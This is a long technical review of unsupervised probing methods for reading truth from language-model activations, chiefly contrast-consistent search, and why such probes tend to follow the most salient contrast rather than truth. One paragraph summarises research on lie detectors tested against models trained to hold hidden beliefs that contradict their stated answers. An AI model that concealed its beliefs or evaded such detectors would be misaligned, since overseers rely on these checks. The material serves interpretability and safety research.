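Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, ran such a check on probes for UnifiedQA and GPT-J. The loss on new questions was sometimes above 0.2, which is the loss of a probe that scores every text 0.4. The trained probes often rated both texts of a pair as true, or both as false, yet their answers were still mostly right. For example, if a probe scored a correct Yes text 0.99 and the No text 0.90, averaging 0.99 with 1 − 0.90 would give 0.545, a correct Yes, even though a probe that respected negation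 could never give both scores. Roger attributes the problem to overfitting and recommends more data or stronger penalties on large weights, so a better-trained probe might be more consistent. Still, the accuracy of these inconsistent probes fits Schouten and Bloem's finding that the consistency term adds little to the accuracy of CCS.

Roger also found that CCS runs from different starting points ended in similar directions, at least on datasets where the method was accurate. The loss permits very many labellings, so something else must explain this similarity. Even untrained probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets when the labels were used to choose their sign. Evidently, a feature that correlates with the right answers was prominent there, and most directions captured some of it.

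### How many features behave like truth

Collin Burns, the first author of the paper that introduced CCS, accepted that a model might have more than one truth-like feature but argued in 2022 that there would be only a few. When a model reads an ordinary question and answer, it can predict the following text better by working out whether the answer is true and whether people would think so. Working out whether Bill Gates would think so rarely improves the prediction enough to justify the computation, unless the prompt mentions him. Researchers could therefore build a short list by repeatedly searching for a feature uncorrelated with those already found. A few more bits of information would then identify the one that represents the model's own view.

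Burns also suggested how to get those bits without labels. On questions that nobody can answer, a feature for human opinion should stay near 50%, while a feature for what a superhuman model believes should be confident one way or the other. People are often confident and wrong, but Burns pointed out that researchers can choose questions on which people have no opinion. That would help rule out a feature for general human opinion, but it would help much less with a feature for the opinion of an astrologer or a conspiracy theorist, who can have confident answers to questions that everyone else leaves open.

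Huben doubted that a very capable model would have only a few truth-like features. Burns had in mind perhaps three: what people believe, what a well-intentioned superhuman AI would say, and what an ill-intentioned one would say. Huben replied that models are good at role-play, so there might be hundreds, including a superhuman version of every political outlook. These would disagree in complicated, overlapping ways, and the majority might be wrong. Huben accepted that the model's own knowledge might have a "stronger signal" than the other features, but wanted an experiment to confirm this.

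Farquhar and colleagues agreed with Huben, arguing that the beliefs of many different groups and famous people are useful for predicting text and that a model has room for a great many features. This is a good reason to expect features that represent these beliefs to exist, but it doesn't fully answer Burns's point that there is little reason for a model to compute most of them when it processes a neutral question. The direct evidence was also thin. Farquhar and colleagues note that when their probes appeared to follow a character's stated opinion, the probes may only have been detecting whether two words in the prompt matched.

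The number of rivals matters less than either side suggests. Choosing one feature out of N takes log₂ N bits, which is less than 2 bits for three features, just over 8 for three hundred, and 10 for 1,024, a number Burns considered manageable. In the best case, each question with a known answer rules out half the remaining candidates and so provides one bit. Such questions are hard to find because a feature that matches the judgments of informed people wherever they can check, and departs from the truth only where they can't, would pass every test with known answers. A single rival of this kind, which is close to the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues described, is enough to prevent these tests from singling out the truth.

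### Twenty directions, perhaps one feature

Roger tested Burns's hope that the list would be short by training CCS probes over twenty rounds, requiring each new probe's direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. The tests used only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. Average accuracy fell only slightly over the twenty rounds. For probes trained on all the datasets together in UnifiedQA, it went from 92% in the first round to 91% in the second. Combinations of these directions often worked well too, so Roger concluded that singling out one of them would take at least 20 bits, far more than the "small number" Burns had hoped for.

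Burns replied in the comments that different directions may still give the same answers. In an example Roger gave in the same discussion, all the true texts sit at the point (1, 1, …, 1) and all the false ones at (−1, −1, …, −1). Every axis then separates the two groups perfectly, so the axes all classify every text the same way even though they are at right angles to one another. Burns suspected that the real activations formed two well-separated clusters, which many different directions can separate.

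In another experiment, Roger removed the single direction from the average false text to the average true text, and both CCS and a supervised probe fell to chance accuracy. Burns took this as a sign that there is only one truth-like feature. But the result is little evidence of how many belief systems a model represents because, as another commenter pointed out, it follows largely from linear algebra. If a linear probe works well and the data are roughly normally distributed, removing a suitable single direction will always destroy the information the probe uses.

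The accuracy figures limit how different these probes can be. If one probe is wrong on 8% of questions and another on 9% of the same questions, they can disagree on at most 17%. They therefore can't represent two very different views of those benchmarks, which supports Burns's reading. But a probe for truth and a probe for informed opinion would also agree almost everywhere on these benchmarks, so twenty copies of one feature would look the same in this experiment as a mixture of the two. Telling them apart would require comparing the probes on questions where the truth and some particular belief system give different answers.

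### Adding more rules of logic

Besides consistency under negation, one could require a probe to respect "and", so that it accepts "Canberra is the capital of Australia and cats are mammals" only if it accepts both halves. The truth probe accepts the combined statement, and the character's probe rejects it because it rejects the half about Canberra, so both are equally consistent. The rule would catch someone answering by coin toss who got No for "cats are mammals" and then Yes for the combined statement.

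There are 2ᵏ ways to assign true or false to k logically independent statements, and each extends without contradiction to all the statements built from them with "and", "or" and "not". The rules of logic determine the values of the compound statements from those of the basic ones, but they don't determine the basic ones. One can add premises that link the basic statements, such as "if Canberra is the capital, Sydney is not", but somebody has to know that those premises are true, and supplying them amounts to supplying labels.

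Farquhar and colleagues make this argument about future methods. They expect extra rules to remove trivial distractors, such as a random word at the end of the prompt, but not the beliefs of other agents, which satisfy the same rules. They compare the problem to an earlier machine learning finding that a system apparently can't identify the separate factors behind its data without some supervision.

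In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) similarly argued that, even if language models have beliefs, consistency alone can't guarantee that a probe has found the truth. They also tested CCS and a supervised probe on LLaMA 30B. Both failed to generalise in basic ways, and CCS sometimes learned features that were uncorrelated with truth. A better probe or a larger model could overturn these results without affecting the conceptual argument.

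Stricter consistency rules might exclude popular opinion while leaving truth in place, since real people contradict themselves and a feature for average opinion may inherit their contradictions. But a model's own estimates are unlikely to be perfectly coherent either, so the same rules could count against the feature researchers want. A carefully worked-out doctrine or a carefully edited fictional world could also satisfy rules that popular opinion fails. Extra rules would probably reduce the number of candidate features, but the most coherent false ones would remain along with the truth.

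### Looking for something beyond consistency

If logic can't separate the truth from a coherent alternative, a method needs other information to do so. According to *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed in 2024 that a representation must meet several conditions, including accuracy, to count as a belief. Accuracy separates the truth from a false doctrine, but checking it requires some questions with known answers. Farquhar and colleagues suggested that models may represent truth in a structurally different way from other features, in which case studying the mechanism could identify the truth without labels. They offered this as a direction for research, not as a result.

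*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) suggests that labels alone may not be enough to identify what a model believes. Cooney built 13 reasoning models with hidden beliefs that contradict what they say, and verified those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Cooney tested four lie detectors: two activation probes, a classifier that uses the model's output probabilities, and a judge that reads the written reasoning. Across 31 ordinary models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all prompted to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models. On the 13 specially trained models, the probes and the probability classifier did much worse. Only the judge remained strong, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in the written reasoning.

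Cooney tested lie detection, not CCS, and detecting lies is a different task from eliciting answers. But both tasks require distinguishing what a model believes from another set of statements it can produce just as fluently, and these probes did so only under favourable conditions.

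## Why a probe follows the feature with the largest contrast

Any labelling can reach the same loss, so something other than the logical rule must determine which one a search returns. In methods that read activations, the main factor is how much the two activations in a contrast pair differ along each direction. Both CCS and the principal-component method tend to find directions along which these differences are large and vary from question to question. They may therefore find truth or any other property that separates the two texts in a pair, including some properties that come from things the texts share.

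### How a shared property gets into the difference

In each pair, one text agrees with the expert's opinion and the other disagrees. An irrelevant word in the prompt appears in both texts, so subtracting one activation from the other should cancel its effect.

An irrelevant word cancels out of the difference between the Yes and No activations only if it changes both by the same amount. Suppose half the questions in a dataset come with one irrelevant word and half with another. Along some direction, the Yes activation exceeds the No activation by 5 in pairs with the first word and by 3 in pairs with the second. Normalisation subtracts the average gap, 4, from the gap in every pair.

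| Word in both texts | Yes minus No | Average gap | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| Second word | 3 | 4 | −1 |

Normalisation has removed the average effect of ending in Yes or No, but not how that effect depends on the irrelevant word. The sign of what remains identifies the irrelevant word without error.

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) gave the general version of this argument in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. They call a feature contrastive if it differs between the members of a pair. A feature that both members share can still produce a contrastive one if the model also represents some combination of the shared feature and the final answer. Their example is "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two things is present. In their algebra, normalisation leaves plus or minus half the difference between the two gaps, which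 here is ½(5 − 3) = 1. The gap between true and false texts can depend on the word in the same way, and normalisation doesn't remove that either.

A model has no obvious reason to represent such combinations, but Laurito and colleagues cite an experiment in which one did. The experimenter put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements about cities, some of which contained the word "not". A linear probe on LLaMA-2-13B could detect whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, even after the experimenter centred the statements with and without "not" separately, much as CCS centres the Yes and No texts. The combination was weaker than either feature alone, appearing only from about the sixth principal component. But subtracting one half of a contrast pair from the other removes much of the stronger variation they share, so even a weak combination may stand out.

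A leftover of ±1 would not displace a truth feature that contributes ±2 to the differences, but gaps of 8 and 2 would leave ±3, which is large enough to displace it.

### The two terms of CCS inside a variance

Laurito and colleagues define a salient feature as a direction with high variance, and they show why CCS favours salience in this sense. Let X be the score of a Yes text along some direction and Y the score of the matching No text. Normalisation makes both average zero over the dataset, so the variance of their difference is

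Var(X − Y) = [E(X²) + E(Y²)] + [−2 E(XY)]

where E means the average over all pairs. The first bracket is large when scores lie far from zero, which is roughly what the confidence term of CCS rewards. The second is positive when the two members of a pair tend to have scores of opposite sign, which is roughly what the consistency term rewards. (The full expansion has a third part, −(E(X) − E(Y))², which normalisation sets to zero.) The principal-component method maximises this sum, so it rewards both properties without any explicit rule about negation.

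This explains why such different methods gave similar results in 2022. Burns and colleagues also tried "bimodal salience search", a third method that looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters. It averaged 70.2%, almost level with the first principal component and a point behind CCS. The ranking varied by model, with the principal component 3.6 points ahead of CCS on RoBERTa and 3.2 points behind on T5. Part of the small average gap may come from the threshold, since CCS learns a constant that can move its cut-off while the other two methods always cut at zero. Farquhar and colleagues later found that CCS and the principal-component method also made similar individual predictions.

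The contrast pairs therefore seem to largely determine which feature the probe finds. They cancel most of the variation between questions, and standard statistical tools can then find the largest variation left. Fry, Fallows and colleagues, in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, add to this evidence with a loss based on the midpoint of each pair and the displacement between its members. At one setting of an adjustable parameter, their loss produced a probe with nearly the same weights as CCS, and they tentatively report higher test accuracy at another setting.

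### Truth against a feature twice its size

Suppose that, after normalisation, truth contributes 1 unit to each activation and an unrelated feature contributes 2, along a direction at right angles. Let t be +1 when the correct answer is Yes and −1 when it is No, and let b be +1 or −1 according to the other feature. Both are balanced, and they are independent of each other. Then

ã⁺ = (t, 2b),  ã⁻ = (−t, −2b),  d = (2t, 4b)

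The first entry of the differences is always +2 or −2, so its variance is 4. The second is always +4 or −4, so its variance is 16, and the first principal component is the second axis. Sorting the questions along this axis recovers b perfectly but predicts the correct answer only 50% of the time. A probe trained with labels would score 100% on the same activations by using the first axis.

Real competing features are seldom independent of truth. Suppose instead that b agrees with t on 80% of questions, as an informed but fallible opinion might. The first principal component then tilts about 19 degrees towards the truth axis, and a question's position along it is approximately 0.66t + 3.77b. The second term is always larger in magnitude, so the sign still follows b on every question and accuracy is 80%. On a benchmark this would look like a good but imperfect truth probe, but all of its errors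 would be on questions where the opinion is wrong.

CCS behaves similarly if its weight vector has a fixed length. In this example the two members of a pair always get opposite scores, so the consistency term is zero along either axis and only the confidence term matters. With a weight vector of length 1 and no added constant, the losses are

along truth: σ(−1)² = 0.072

along the other feature: σ(−2)² = 0.014

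Doubling the weight on truth would also bring its loss down to 0.014, so with unlimited weights the loss alone does not favour either feature. The difference in contrast matters when training stops early or penalises large weights, because the probe needs twice the weight on truth to reach the same confidence. Roger recommended stronger penalties on large weights to reduce overfitting. By this arithmetic, they would also push the probe more strongly towards whichever feature has the larger contrast.

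The size of truth's contrast also depends on which questions are in the dataset. If a fraction p of the correct answers are Yes, the variance of the truth entry in d is 16p(1 − p). This is 4 for a balanced dataset, 1.44 when 90% of the answers are Yes and 0.16 when 99% are. A balanced competitor that contributes only 0.7 units has a variance of 1.96, which is smaller than truth's in a balanced dataset but larger at 90%. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* showed that unbalanced training labels can make CCS fail. Real activations don't always match this calculation, since the probes that Canavan and colleagues fitted only on incorrect solutions still worked well.

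### What each term of the loss contributes

Schouten and Bloem's ablations on Llama-2-7b show how much CCS depends on size. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy over 30 random starting points for each set of terms kept in the loss.

| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 1 | 66 ± 11 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 ± 0 | 96 ± 8 | 64 ± 13 |
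| Cities | 99 ± 0 | 98 ± 4 | 70 ± 14 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 ± 0 | 94 ± 0 | 67 ± 9 |
| Film reviews | 87 ± 0 | 81 ± 9 | 60 ± 6 |

Removing the confidence term lowered accuracy by 26 to 35 points. Removing the consistency term lowered it by at most 6 points, and not at all on Amazon reviews. The consistency term made the results steadier, though. Without it, accuracy on translations and film reviews varied by 8 or 9 points between starts. Schouten and Bloem ran this test only on datasets where CCS already worked well, so it doesn't show what the consistency term contributes when truth is not the strongest contrast.

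Blocking the 0.5 answer in other ways did not make up for the loss of the confidence term. Schouten and Bloem tried fixing the length of the weight vector at one and removing every direction along which the training activations did not vary. With either change or both, a probe trained on the consistency term alone never averaged above 77% on any of the five datasets.

The consistency term alone can favor a direction with no contrast over one with a clear contrast. If the activations hardly vary along a direction and both members of a pair score 0.1, the sigmoid turns both scores into 0.525. These probabilities nearly add up to one, so the consistency term is only 0.0025. Along a direction with a clear but uneven contrast, where the scores are 2 and −1, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.27, and the consistency term is 0.022, about nine times larger. Adding the confidence term reverses the order,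 with a total loss of 0.278 for the first direction and 0.095 for the second.

The confidence term has this effect because probabilities near 0 or 1 require scores far from zero. A weight vector of fixed length can only produce such scores by pointing where the activations are large. Schouten and Bloem checked this on film reviews by comparing the learned directions with the principal components of the activations. Probes trained only for consistency were nearly orthogonal to the high-variance directions. Those trained only for confidence had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first principal component, whereas unrelated directions would have a cosine near zero. Probes trained with full CCS fell in between.

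The confidence term pulls the probe towards high-variance features. This usually helps, because people who build contrast pairs try to make truth the main difference between the two texts. But if another feature is more salient than truth, the term pulls the probe towards that feature instead.

### Contrast relative to other variation

Schouten and Bloem argue that a probe should instead look for "relative contrast consistency". A direction has this property if the members of each pair have opposite scores there and the size of the contrast is large compared with how much the activations vary along it anyway. They express this in two ways. For the scores X and Y along a direction of length one, with sums over all pairs,

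difference form: maximise Σ(X − Y)² − Σ(X² + Y²), which equals −2 ΣXY

ratio form: maximise Σ(X − Y)² / Σ(X² + Y²)

Each is an eigenproblem, a standard matrix calculation that returns a full set of directions ranked by eigenvalue. Unlike CCS, it needs no random starting point. Using the sums X + Y instead of the differences gives the same directions in reverse order. Removing the confidence bracket from the decomposition by Laurito and colleagues leaves the consistency bracket, which is the difference form.

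Adding a third direction, called clutter, to the two-feature example shows how the criteria differ. Each text scores +3 or −3 along this direction at random, independently of the other text in its pair. The entries below are averages per pair.

| Direction | Variance of differences | Difference form | Ratio form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth (±1, opposite signs) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Other feature (±2, opposite signs) | 16 | 8 | 2 |
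| Clutter (±3, unrelated signs) | 18 | 0 | 1 |

The principal-component method now returns the clutter, which isn't a contrast. The difference form excludes the clutter but still ranks the other feature above truth. In the ratio form, truth and the other feature tie, because the ratio reaches its maximum of 2 whenever the two members of every pair have exactly opposite scores, however large those scores are. Every mixture of the two features also scores 2, so the ratio form can't distinguish between directions in the plane they span.

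In real data, other variation would break the tie. If something unrelated adds the same amount to both members of a pair, with variance n², a feature of size f has a ratio of 2f²/(f² + n²). With n² = 1 along both directions, truth scores 1 and the other feature 1.6, so the larger feature still scores higher. If n² were 9 along the other feature's direction, its ratio would drop to 0.62 and truth would score higher. The ratio therefore favours features whose contrast is large relative to the unrelated variation along their direction, and it helps truth only if truth has the larger contrast by that measure.

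The table below gives accuracies in per cent from Schouten and Bloem for six cases. The activations come from either the answer itself or the full stop after it.

| Dataset, token | First principal component | CCS, lowest to highest | Difference form | Ratio form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, full stop | 56 | 92–92 | 93 | 94 |
| Cities, full stop | 51 | 98–99 | 99 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews, full stop | 53 | 92–93 | 93 | 93 |
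| SNLI (textual inference), answer | 77 | 49–90 | 82 | 73 |
| COPA (common sense), answer | 54 | 51–68 | 53 | 52 |
| RTE (textual inference), answer | 49 | 46–61 | 50 | 50 |

In the first three cases the principal-component method failed, while CCS and both relative forms succeeded. Schouten and Bloem think the first component was probably a direction with high overall variance, like the clutter in the example. Truth was on the fourth component for comparisons and on the second for the other two cases. CCS is therefore not fully equivalent to the principal-component method, because the consistency term in CCS matters when a large variation does not flip within pairs.

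On SNLI, the outcome of CCS depended heavily on where training started, and one run scored 90% while another was at chance. This is expected when several contrasts have similar strength. On COPA and RTE, even the relative forms stayed near chance. The second principal component scored 68% on RTE, so the activations contained useful information. Schouten and Bloem did not identify what the first direction represented on RTE, but they investigated COPA.

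### Sentiment in a common-sense dataset

In COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives), a typical item gives the event "The bar closed" and asks whether the more likely cause is that it was crowded or that it was 3 AM. Each text in a contrast pair contains the whole question, and one ends in "choice 1" and the other in "choice 2". The two options are meant to differ in plausibility, but they also describe different events, and one is often more pleasant than the other.

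Two eigenvalues stood out from the rest, not just one. Schouten and Bloem therefore looked at how the top direction scored individual answers.

| Event | Unpleasant answer | Score | Pleasant answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scientist conducted an experiment. | She fabricated her data. | 3.91 | She validated her theory. | −2.94 |
| The woman filed a restraining order against the man. | The man stalked her. | 3.32 | The man called her. | −2.48 |
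| The smoke alarm went off. | I burnt my dinner. | 3.06 | I lit a candle. | −2.18 |
| The man contemplated the painting. | He collapsed. | 3.28 | He felt in awe. | −1.59 |

The plausible answer is the pleasant one in the scientist and painting examples, and the unpleasant one in the restraining order and smoke alarm examples. When the two options were about equally good or bad, such as the gas pedal making the car accelerate or making its door open, both scores were close to zero. The top direction therefore seems to measure how bad the chosen event is. It predicted the right answer 53% of the time over the dataset.

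The second direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS runs at 68%. The model evidently represented plausibility, but less strongly than sentiment.

The ratio form did no better than the others because sentiment flips within these pairs just as plausibility does. Any pair built from two different options contrasts every property on which those options differ, whereas a statement and its direct negation would at least describe the same event. Laurito's mechanism, in which shared words leak into the difference, isn't needed to explain this result.

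The eigenvalues indicated that COPA did not isolate one feature. But people had to read the examples to recognise sentiment, and they needed correct labels to confirm that the second direction was the useful one. Readers can easily tell good events from bad ones. A competing feature would be harder to recognise on questions whose answers people can't judge, particularly if that feature were a plausible theory.

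### Variance as a measure of salience

If salience means variance among the differences, the principal-component method finds the most salient direction by definition. That CCS also does so is an empirical claim, and the results at the full stop contradict its simplest form, since CCS found truth there although another direction had more variance. The strength of the consistent part, −2E(XY), predicts what CCS finds better than variance does. Wherever CCS gave nearly the same accuracy from every start, the difference form matched it almost exactly. With this refinement, the account fits Canavan and colleagues' more recent finding that most of the elicitation methods they tested followed the most salient feature.

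Burns and colleagues pointed out another weakness of variance in an appendix. It depends on the scale at which a network stores a feature, and that scale can change without affecting the network's behavior if later layers undo the change. In the two-feature example, tripling the scale of truth would raise the variance of its differences from 4 to 36, above the other feature's 16, while the network's outputs stayed the same. The principal-component method would then switch from the other feature to truth.

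Bimodal salience search avoids this dependence on scale by minimising the variance inside the two clusters divided by the total variance, a ratio that rescaling leaves unchanged. In the two-feature example, the differences along either axis form two perfectly tight clusters, so truth and the other feature both score zero. The search therefore doesn't favour the larger feature, but it doesn't favour truth either. It can only rule out mixtures of the two, which form looser clusters.

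Labels give a reason to choose a direction other than the one with the most variance, and methods differ in how much weight they give the labels. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) places several methods on one scale using continuum regression, a statistical technique from 1990. At one end, a supervised probe is chosen only for how well its direction predicts the labels. Subtracting the average activation of one class from that of the other gives equal weight to prediction and variance. Giving variance more weight, which makes sense when the labels are unreliable, moves the direction towards the first principal component. An unsupervised search has no labels to weigh against variance.

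A probe that ignores variance can instead fit noise. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that probes fitted to labels by ordinary least squares, with no penalty on large weights, concentrated on low-variance directions that were mostly noise. The relation between these directions and the labels was no stronger than sampling error would produce, and it did not reappear on a separate set of prompts. Swapping activations along these directions also did not change the model's output as swapping along a real feature would. Preferring high variance protects an unsupervised probe from this noise but exposes it to any competing feature that the model represents more strongly than truth.

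## The first experiments: random words and a character's opinion

If an unsupervised probe follows the feature with the largest contrast, adding a strong enough feature to a dataset should make the probe follow that feature instead. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in 2023. In four experiments, they changed only the wording of the prompts and checked what the probes found. In a fifth, they compared the predictions of two methods.

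### Models and scoring

The experiments used three models. T5-11B, with 11 billion parameters, had been part of the 2022 tests. T5-FLAN-XXL is a version of it trained further to follow instructions, and Chinchilla-70B is larger, with 70 billion parameters. The datasets were film reviews (IMDb), yes-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), short texts to sort by topic (DBpedia) and, for one experiment, TruthfulQA.

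Farquhar and colleagues ran CCS, the principal-component method and k-means on each. K-means sorts the differences between paired activations into two clusters. They used a probe with random weights as the floor and logistic regression with labels as the ceiling. They ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported every seed, not just the one with the lowest loss, so their results also show how often CCS finds a given feature.

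The experimenters assign the added feature at random, so they can score each probe separately against the correct answers and the added feature. The table shows both scores for film reviews that come with a random opinion from a character called Alice.

| Review | Alice's opinion | Probe that follows the review | Probe that follows Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive |
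| Positive | Negative | Positive | Negative |
| Negative | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Negative | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| Accuracy on sentiment | | 100% | 50% |
| Accuracy on Alice's opinion | | 50% | 100% |

The second score matters because a probe can be at chance on sentiment without having found anything else.

### "Banana" or "Shed"

In the ordinary prompt, each pair of texts contains the same film review, with its sentiment labelled "positive" in one text and "negative" in the other. The modified version adds "Banana" to the end of both texts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest.

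All the unsupervised methods did well on Chinchilla with the ordinary prompt, but adding the extra word reduced their accuracy on sentiment to 50%. The principal-component method and k-means sorted the reviews by the extra word instead. Many CCS probes also identified the word perfectly, but others that differed only in their starting weights did not.

Both texts of a pair end in the same extra word, so the probe can detect that word only in combination with the answer before it. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (Marks, 2024) tested such combinations with "Alice:" and "Bob:". Marks set out to disprove that models represent them, but found them in every case he checked. A commenter tried something similar with Amazon reviews on another model and got at most 75% accuracy for the combination, compared with over 90% for each of its parts, so the effect may vary between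 models.

The outcome also varied between datasets. For Chinchilla on the topic questions, the correct choice lay along the first principal component and the extra word along the second. The principal-component method and k-means still found the right answers, while CCS sometimes found the answers and sometimes the word. This would be expected if the relative size of the contrasts decides the outcome. T5-11B behaved much like Chinchilla on film reviews and passage questions, with lower accuracy throughout. The instruction-trained model was less affected by the extra word, though some of its CCS probes still picked out the word.

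The original experiment used logistic regression as a ceiling, but Farquhar and colleagues measured its accuracy on the same examples they had fitted it to. A linear probe with enough inputs can fit almost any labels, so high accuracy on those examples doesn't prove that sentiment was still readable after the change. Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B with separate training and test reviews. Logistic regression scored 94%, which shows that sentiment was still readable, but the unsupervised methods missed it, with CCS averaging 53% and the principal-component method 51%. Five other open models gave comparable results.

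### Alice states her opinion

No real dataset would have "Banana" at the end of its film reviews, so Farquhar and colleagues also tried something closer to ordinary text. In outline, the prompt contains:

1. a statement that Alice is an expert on the sentiment of film reviews and that everyone copies her answers
2. the review
3. "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random
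4. the words "What do you think? I think it is"
5. "positive" in one text of the pair and "negative" in the other

On Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. The CCS seeds no longer split into two groups. The same problem occurred with activations from other layers.

A single mention of Alice's opinion was enough to redirect the probes on Chinchilla and T5-11B. The instruction-trained T5 model needed more repetition, so its main test stated the opinion five times in different sentences, and its probes then followed Alice's opinion too. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that instruction training made the model more robust, which is plausible because the two T5 models are otherwise closely related.

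According to the prompt, everyone copies Alice, so a model trained to predict text should predict that the speaker will agree with her. Agreement with Alice is therefore a good predictor of the last word, and it isn't surprising that the model represents it strongly. A passing remark from someone with no such reputation would be a fairer test of how easily an opinion displaces the answer.

In the repetition by Laurito and colleagues, the effect was weaker. On Mistral-7B with the same kind of prompt, CCS averaged 56% on sentiment and the principal-component method 68%, against a supervised ceiling of 85%. Most CCS probes were near chance on sentiment, but only a few predicted Alice's opinion instead. On this model, the opinion therefore disrupted the search for sentiment more often than it replaced sentiment as the feature found. Alice's opinion also often interfered with the probes on the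 other open models, but less than in the original experiment.

### Alice's opinion is only implied

In the next experiment, Alice never gives her view of the text being classified. Each question asks for the topic of a DBpedia text and offers two of the dataset's fourteen topics, one right and one wrong. The prompt begins with three examples that Alice has answered. In the ordinary version, all her answers are correct. In the modified version, she answers wrongly whenever the text is about a company, with the explanation that she is an anti-capitalist who avoids saying "company". The new question follows, and one text of the pair ends with Alice saying "Choice 1", the other with her saying "Choice 2".

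Half the texts were about companies. A probe that predicts Alice's opinion gets all of these wrong and all the others right, so its overall accuracy is 50%. Overall accuracy therefore can't determine the probe's sign, and the wrong sign would make the probe look right about companies and wrong about everything else. To avoid this, Farquhar and colleagues chose the sign using only the texts on other topics.

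On Chinchilla, almost half the CCS probes gave Alice's answers on company texts and did well on the other texts. The principal-component method and k-means mostly gave the correct topic. But the activations formed four visible clusters, separated by the correct choice and by whether the text was about a company, so these methods might also have been able to find Alice's rule.

This result did not replicate on other models. On T5-FLAN-XXL, the probes were accurate with both prompts. On T5-11B, CCS scored about 60% on topics other than companies even when Alice answered everything correctly, though it did much better on companies. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that these probes had mostly learned to distinguish companies from everything else. Making half the texts about companies had apparently created a strong competing feature by accident.

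Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect on three smaller open models. None of their CCS probes on Mistral-7B followed Alice on company texts, and the principal-component method got every company text right. Yet when the models were asked directly, Alice's behaviour lowered their accuracy on company texts from 96% to 39% for Mistral-7B, from 97% to 17% for Llama-3-8B and from 98% to 39% for Phi-2. Mistral's probes therefore recovered the correct topic, as unsupervised elicitation is meant to do, even though its prompted answers followed Alice. Laurito and colleagues think model size explains the difference from Chinchilla. That fits the results on the two 11-billion-parameter models, but these models also differ in many other ways.

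The probes that followed Alice were also not clearly wrong. The final sentence is about what Alice says, and the examples before it indicate that she picks the other topic when a text is about a company. A probe for the truth of the whole sentence would therefore follow her. Farquhar and colleagues score the probe on the text's actual topic, which is what a user would care about but isn't clearly what the prompt is about.

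### Three prompts for the same questions

The TruthfulQA experiment compares three prompts that someone might reasonably choose, without adding a competing feature. The default prompt contains a question, an answer and a request to judge whether the answer is true. The "literal" prompt begins with instructions to read the question literally, research it carefully and avoid common myths. In the "professor" prompt, a Professor Smith receives those instructions.

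On Chinchilla, the literal and professor prompts gave higher accuracy than the default, especially for the principal-component method and k-means. The differences were less systematic on T5-FLAN-XXL, and accuracy on T5-11B was mostly at chance with every prompt. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detected knowledge would not depend on such details. But an instruction to read a claim literally can change what the claim means, so the added text is not entirely irrelevant. Their practical point, that a user without labels can't tell which prompt gives the more accurate probe, is harder to answer.

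Laurito and colleagues found the scores on TruthfulQA too variable to support a conclusion and thought many of its questions were ambiguous. They got a clearer result on CommonClaim, a dataset of true and false statements, many designed to mislead. The table gives average accuracy for Mistral-7B in per cent.

| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First principal component | 66 | 79 | 79 |
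| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |
| Supervised ceiling | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Zero-shot prompting | 72 | 71 | 65 |

The ceiling barely changed across the three prompts, so the correct answers were about equally readable with each, but how well the unsupervised methods found them depended on the prompt. A user could not have picked the best prompt for the probes by looking at the model's own answers, which were least accurate with the professor prompt.

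### How often two methods agree

The last experiment asks whether the logical rule in CCS leads it to different answers from the principal-component method. If two methods have accuracies a and b and make their mistakes independently, they should give the same answer on this share of questions:

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Two methods that are each 80% accurate would agree 68% of the time if their errors were independent. Farquhar and colleagues calculated this expected agreement for each combination of model and dataset, averaging over ten CCS seeds. The actual agreement was higher every time, which they took as a sign that the consistency condition does little.

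Two methods can agree more often than independence predicts, though, just because some questions are easier than others. Suppose that both methods are always right on half the questions and that each is right 60% of the time, independently, on the other half. Both are then 80% accurate overall, but they agree on 76% of questions without having anything else in common. The observed agreement is therefore consistent with both methods finding the same feature, but doesn't show that they do. The two methods also clearly differ on the city statements that Schouten and Bloem read at the full stop.

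### Following an opinion or matching two words

When Alice states her opinion, a text agrees with her exactly when its last word matches the one she used. A probe that detects this repetition would score 100% on Alice's opinion without representing Alice or what she thinks. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this explanation fits their results just as well. Stating the opinion several times doesn't rule this out, because each repetition adds another matching word.

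Different prompts could separate the effect of Alice's opinion from that of the word "positive". Saying that Alice "loved the film" would make her opinion clear without repeating the word. Another prompt could include the word without attributing it to anyone. If the probes tracked the word just as well in that case, the result would have little to do with opinions.

Word matching may also explain part of the success with ordinary prompts. Marks points out that a probe could judge these film reviews well by checking whether a word like "great" in the review goes with "positive" at the end. In that case, the experiment would show that the method picks out an exact repetition over a loose match between related words. The method would still have failed, but the result would provide little evidence about what happens when knowledge competes with belief.

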